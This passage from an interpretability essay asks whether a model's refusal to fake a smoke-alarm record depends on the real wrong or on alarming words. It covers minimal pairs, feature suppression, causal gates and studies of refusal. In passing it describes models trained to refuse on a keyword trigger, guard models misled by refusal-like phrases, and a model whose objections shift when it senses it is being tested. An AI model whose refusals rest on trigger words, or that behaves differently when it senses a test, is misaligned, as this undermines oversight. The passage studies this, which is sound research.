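To test whether the objection depends on F, researchers suppress F in the original model and check whether the model then signs the record. They also need to suppress random features as a control, and to keep the suppression no stronger than necessary. Testing F's links to neighbouring features is not enough.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but surviving doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never rolled.

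The same can happen inside a model. For example, an employee might write that an inspector tested the alarms with fake smoke. The word "fake" pushes the model towards objecting, but it also activates a feature for testing equipment, which cancels the push, so the model signs. The signature depends on the equipment feature, which depends on "fake", but the model would also have signed without that word.

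Mueller concludes that researchers shouldn't assume dependence carries over from link to link in a causal chain unless every route passes through a single bottleneck. They have to change the beginning of the chain and look at the final output. In the smoke-alarm example, this means changing whether the inspection took place.

### Minimal pairs for the smoke alarms

The original request contains alarming words and a real wrong, so either could explain the objection. Three more requests separate them:

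| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the alarms | "Nobody tested the smoke alarms at 14 Mill Lane, so fake a record and sign them off as passed." | "We didn't test the smoke alarms at 14 Mill Lane. Sign them off as passed." |
| Somebody tested the alarms | "Nobody was home at 14 Mill Lane when we tested the smoke alarms with fake smoke. Sign them off as passed." | "We tested the smoke alarms at 14 Mill Lane. Sign them off as passed." |

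The researcher runs each request with and without a line in the system prompt that invites objections, such as "Tell the user if you object to a request", which makes eight prompts. The two plain requests differ only in "didn't test" and "tested", so they are nearly a minimal pair. However, the model could be responding to the negation itself, so the request about the van is also needed.

The next table shows what the model would do if its objection rested on each of five possible causes.

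| Cause of the objection | No test, alarming words | No test, plain words | Test, alarming words | Test, plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the situation | objects | objects | signs | signs |
| the alarming words | objects | signs | objects | signs |
| the invitation | objects only if invited | objects only if invited | objects only if invited | objects only if invited |
| the situation and the invitation together | objects only if invited | objects only if invited | signs | signs |
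| either the situation or the words | objects | objects | objects | signs |

Each row is different, so the replies alone could distinguish the five causes if the model behaved this consistently, but real models are less consistent. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately and found that harm mattered far more, although in one test the model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8% of harmless prompts that did not.

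The graph and the interventions should then be consistent with the replies. The table below shows the expected results for the original request with the invitation. "False record" is feature F.

| Cause of the objection | Main path in the graph | Suppress "false record" | Suppress the features for alarming words | Suppress "objection invited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the situation | through "false record" | signs | objects | objects |
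| the alarming words | from "fake" to a general feature for harm | objects | signs | objects |
| the invitation | through "objection invited" | objects | objects | signs |
| the situation and the invitation together | through both features | signs | objects | signs |
| either the situation or the words | two separate paths | objects | objects | objects |

In the last row, no single intervention stops the objection. The result would be the same if none of the three features contributed to the objection.

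Published work can help with choosing prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how much individual words contribute to refusals, which is useful because a word that alarms a reader may have little effect on a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) gives an example of how to match prompts. It compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four prompts that match closely in topic and surface form. The paper notes that such tight matching may underrepresent ambiguous and borderline cases, which are often the ones where people disagree about an objection.

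It also describes refusal as a shared commitment that the model then specifies differently for each type. A feature for that commitment would be active whatever the reason for the refusal, so it can't be F.

Researchers can test the method on a model whose cue they know. *Refuse without Refusal* describes five training sets built from the same 256 harmful requests. In each set, the researchers added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained one keyword, such as "steal" or "shoot". Each resulting model complied less often with harmless requests containing its own keyword, but about as often as before with other harmless requests. If the attribution graph for one of these refusals showed a path through a convincing "harm" feature but no influence from the keyword, the method would have failed.

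A few rewordings are not enough to show that an objection survives rewording. If a model objects to all of 10 randomly chosen rewordings, it could still fail to object to up to about a quarter of all possible ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 rewordings without a failure, that limit falls to about 5%. Researchers also need to repeat the intervention on each rewording, since the model might object every time but for different reasons. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar question about AI agents that stop at the limits of what they may do, namely whether an internal representation of such a limit would survive different wording, a different task and a different model.

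Another test is to suppress the model's response to wording and check whether its response to the situation remains. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) studies guard models, which screen text for harm and can be misled by phrases typical of refusals. It trains switches on attention heads and neurons to see whether suppressing some of them stops these phrases from misleading the model while preserving its recognition of genuine refusals. In the smoke-alarm example, suppressing the right components should stop the objection to fake smoke but not the objection to the false record. If suppressing any set of components fails to separate the two, the model may be using the same components for both.

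### Causes that can stand in for one another

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways two causes can combine. In an AND gate, the effect needs both. In an OR gate, either is enough (overdetermination). In an ADDER gate, each contributes part of the effect. The table shows the strength of an objection with two causes, from 0 (no objection) to 1 (full strength).

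| Gate | Both present | Remove one | Remove both | Add one to a harmless request | Add both to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing one cause at a time reveals AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates, while adding one cause at a time reveals OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits only remove causes, so they tend to miss causes that back each other up. Mueller recommends using both tests, and Chen, Yang and colleagues propose a method that combines them. An edge that matters only when removed belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when added belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both tests belongs to an ADDER gate.

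They tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect, and removing two inputs to an ADDER gate had a much larger effect than removing one. Both results were expected, but the researchers had sorted the edges using the same kinds of intervention, so the check is not fully independent.

Nearly all the inputs to an OR gate had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different functions. If refusals work the same way, an OR gate would be more likely to join two features for the false record than to join the false record and the word "fake". Suppressing only one of those two features would leave the objection in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the objection did not rest on the situation. However, this finding comes from one task in a small model, so it is weak evidence about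 refusals.

The harm-detection features in Anthropic's study of Haiku's wrong answers may form an OR gate, since inhibiting one of them did not reliably restore the right answer. Opus 4.6's signal for being tested looks more like an input to an ADDER gate, since inhibiting it made the model object less often but did not end its objections.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. If two children's rocks hit a bottle at once, the break is overdetermined. If the first rock breaks the bottle and the second would have broken it a moment later, the first preempts the second. Preemption is easier to detect because removing the first rock reveals the second. The dormant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found are an example of preemption, because they switch on when researchers suppress others.

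In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has some measurable effect by itself. But redundancy in general is common and may increase with model size and training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) examined the attention heads that let models copy earlier text. Soon after a model acquired this ability, removing an essential head left a median of 5% of it, while removing a random other head left 99% to 102%. By the end of training, removing single heads no longer worked as a test in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The smallest group whose removal destroyed the ability had grown from one or two heads to three.

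Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impossible, since a graph with 20 candidate features has 190 pairs and about a million combinations. Minimal pairs require fewer tests. The plain request about the untested alarms omits the words "nobody" and "fake", so they can't be a second cause there. If the model objects to that request but signs when "false record" is suppressed, the objection there depends on the situation. If suppressing "false record" in the original request doesn't stop the objection, the alarming words are probably a second cause.

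### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of paired prompts to find features that only one of the prompts activates. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, kept the prompt the same and edited the model's weights to change its answer about a single fact. For example, they made Gemma-2 2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built graphs of the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

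Because the prompt is identical, its wording can't explain a difference. The features that appeared concerned Rome, as well as ancient Rome, Roman mythology and the papacy. The features that disappeared included ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution.

But the activation of almost every node in the graph changes after an edit. Across 500 edits, 96.2% of the nodes in the new graphs had become more active. Friedman and Song therefore set a minimum size for a change to count, based on how much the features changed on prompts about other facts, which the edit should not affect. Only 14.0% of the nodes in the new graphs had increased by more than this minimum, and 3.2% of the nodes in the old graphs had decreased by more than it.

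The researchers tested the features by changing the top 5% as a group in the unedited model, across 24 edits. Without the minimum, activating the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of the most influential features. Suppressing the features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, compared with 41.3 for the most influential ones. With the minimum, suppressing the features that had disappeared did worse, lowering the score by 24.8, compared with 35.3 for the most influential ones. The comparison therefore added little to an ordinary graph for finding the causes of the original answer.

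The edit also made the CLT less accurate. On the edited prompts, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, so error nodes accounted for more of the computation. Some of the top features recurred in up to 12 of 25 unrelated edits, which suggests they reflect the editing method rather than the facts.

*Circuit-Diff* covers only facts of this kind, but the same idea could be applied to the cleaning refusal. Researchers could edit Haiku so that it treats a mixture of bleach and ammonia as harmless, then send the original request. If the model still refused, the refusal would probably not depend on that fact. The result would be uncertain because such edits don't always affect the model consistently in longer texts. Only Anthropic could run the test on Haiku.

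In the smoke-alarm example, the relevant fact is in the prompt, so the researcher has to change the prompt. They could still borrow the idea of a minimum difference by first comparing the graphs for several rewordings of the same situation and recording how much each feature varies. The features worth testing are those that differ more between "didn't test" and "tested" than they do between rewordings.

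### Whether substance is only a richer set of cues

A sceptic could reject the distinction between wording and situation. The model receives only text about the smoke alarms, so anything it represents about the situation must come from words. On this view, the "false record" feature is just a more complicated detector of wording than the "fake" feature.

The model learns about the situation only from the text, as does a person who reads the employee's message in another city. We would still say that this person objected to the false record if they objected however the employee phrased it and had no problem with fake smoke. We can tell whether a response depends on the situation or on a word by checking whether it extends to new texts that share only the situation or to those that contain the word.

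Features can generalise in this way. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active when the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended in a table of astronomical observations, and when it had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could work out that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume.

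Haiku gave 1995 a probability of 98.6%. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the most likely year became 1998. The two texts and the sum have almost no wording in common, so a list of words would not explain where the original feature is active.

A "false record" feature should pass a similar test. It should be active when a nurse records a blood pressure that nobody measured or an examiner grades essays that nobody read, and suppressing it should weaken the model's objections in those cases too. Mueller recommends testing on examples that differ in controlled ways from those that researchers used to find a mechanism. The nurse and examiner cases would be suitable if the researcher had found the feature using only examples about smoke alarms.

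How later parts of the model use the feature also matters. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes information from representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't use them to represent anything. A state represents something only if the system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about. If the "false record" feature only triggers a standard apology, it might just be working as an alarm. If it also leads the model to offer to book an inspection and to leave other properties' records unchanged, the model is using the feature in a way that depends on what it is about.

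A large enough collection of cues could pass any finite set of tests, so the tests can only show the degree to which an objection rests on the situation. Haiku's reliance on familiar names works for most people it has read about but fails for a well-known author whose papers it confuses with someone else's. An objection might likewise be triggered by false records of all kinds, only by false safety records, or only by false records that the user admits to. Researchers can find out which of these triggers it, and this is more useful than deciding whether to call it substance.

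### Dependence, values and sincerity

If all five premises hold, the model objects because of the false record, but this doesn't show that it cares about the tenants. A tax form that rejects an impossible date also responds to a fact, without valuing honesty. A model might object to false records because tenants could die in a fire, because the agency could face a lawsuit, or because training penalised signing such records. The "false record" feature could be the first step in each case, so suppressing it would stop all three objections.

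Changing the prompt could help distinguish concern for tenants from concern about the agency's liability. If the building is empty and due for demolition, an objection based on concern for tenants should weaken, but one based on liability might not. Another test is to ask the model only to correct the spelling in a record that shows a broken alarm. A model that is concerned about tenants should mention the alarm even though nobody asked about it. Consistent results across many such cases would be evidence of a stable aim in Marks and colleagues' behavioural sense. Neither graphs nor prompts can settle the philosophical question of whether this amounts to holding a value.

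Sincerity is a separate issue because it depends on whether the stated reason matches the actual cause. As with the sick notes, checking it requires a second graph, here starting from the word "tenants" in the reply. Even if the two graphs matched, the model might have given the true reason by chance, because it had learned that people expect that reason.

A model can also recognise a wrong without objecting to it. *Minionese* (2026) summarises earlier research that found one direction for harmfulness where the model reads the instruction and a separate direction for refusal just after it. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when its refusal was suppressed. If the letting agency's model signed the false record, its "false record" feature might therefore be just as active as when it objected.
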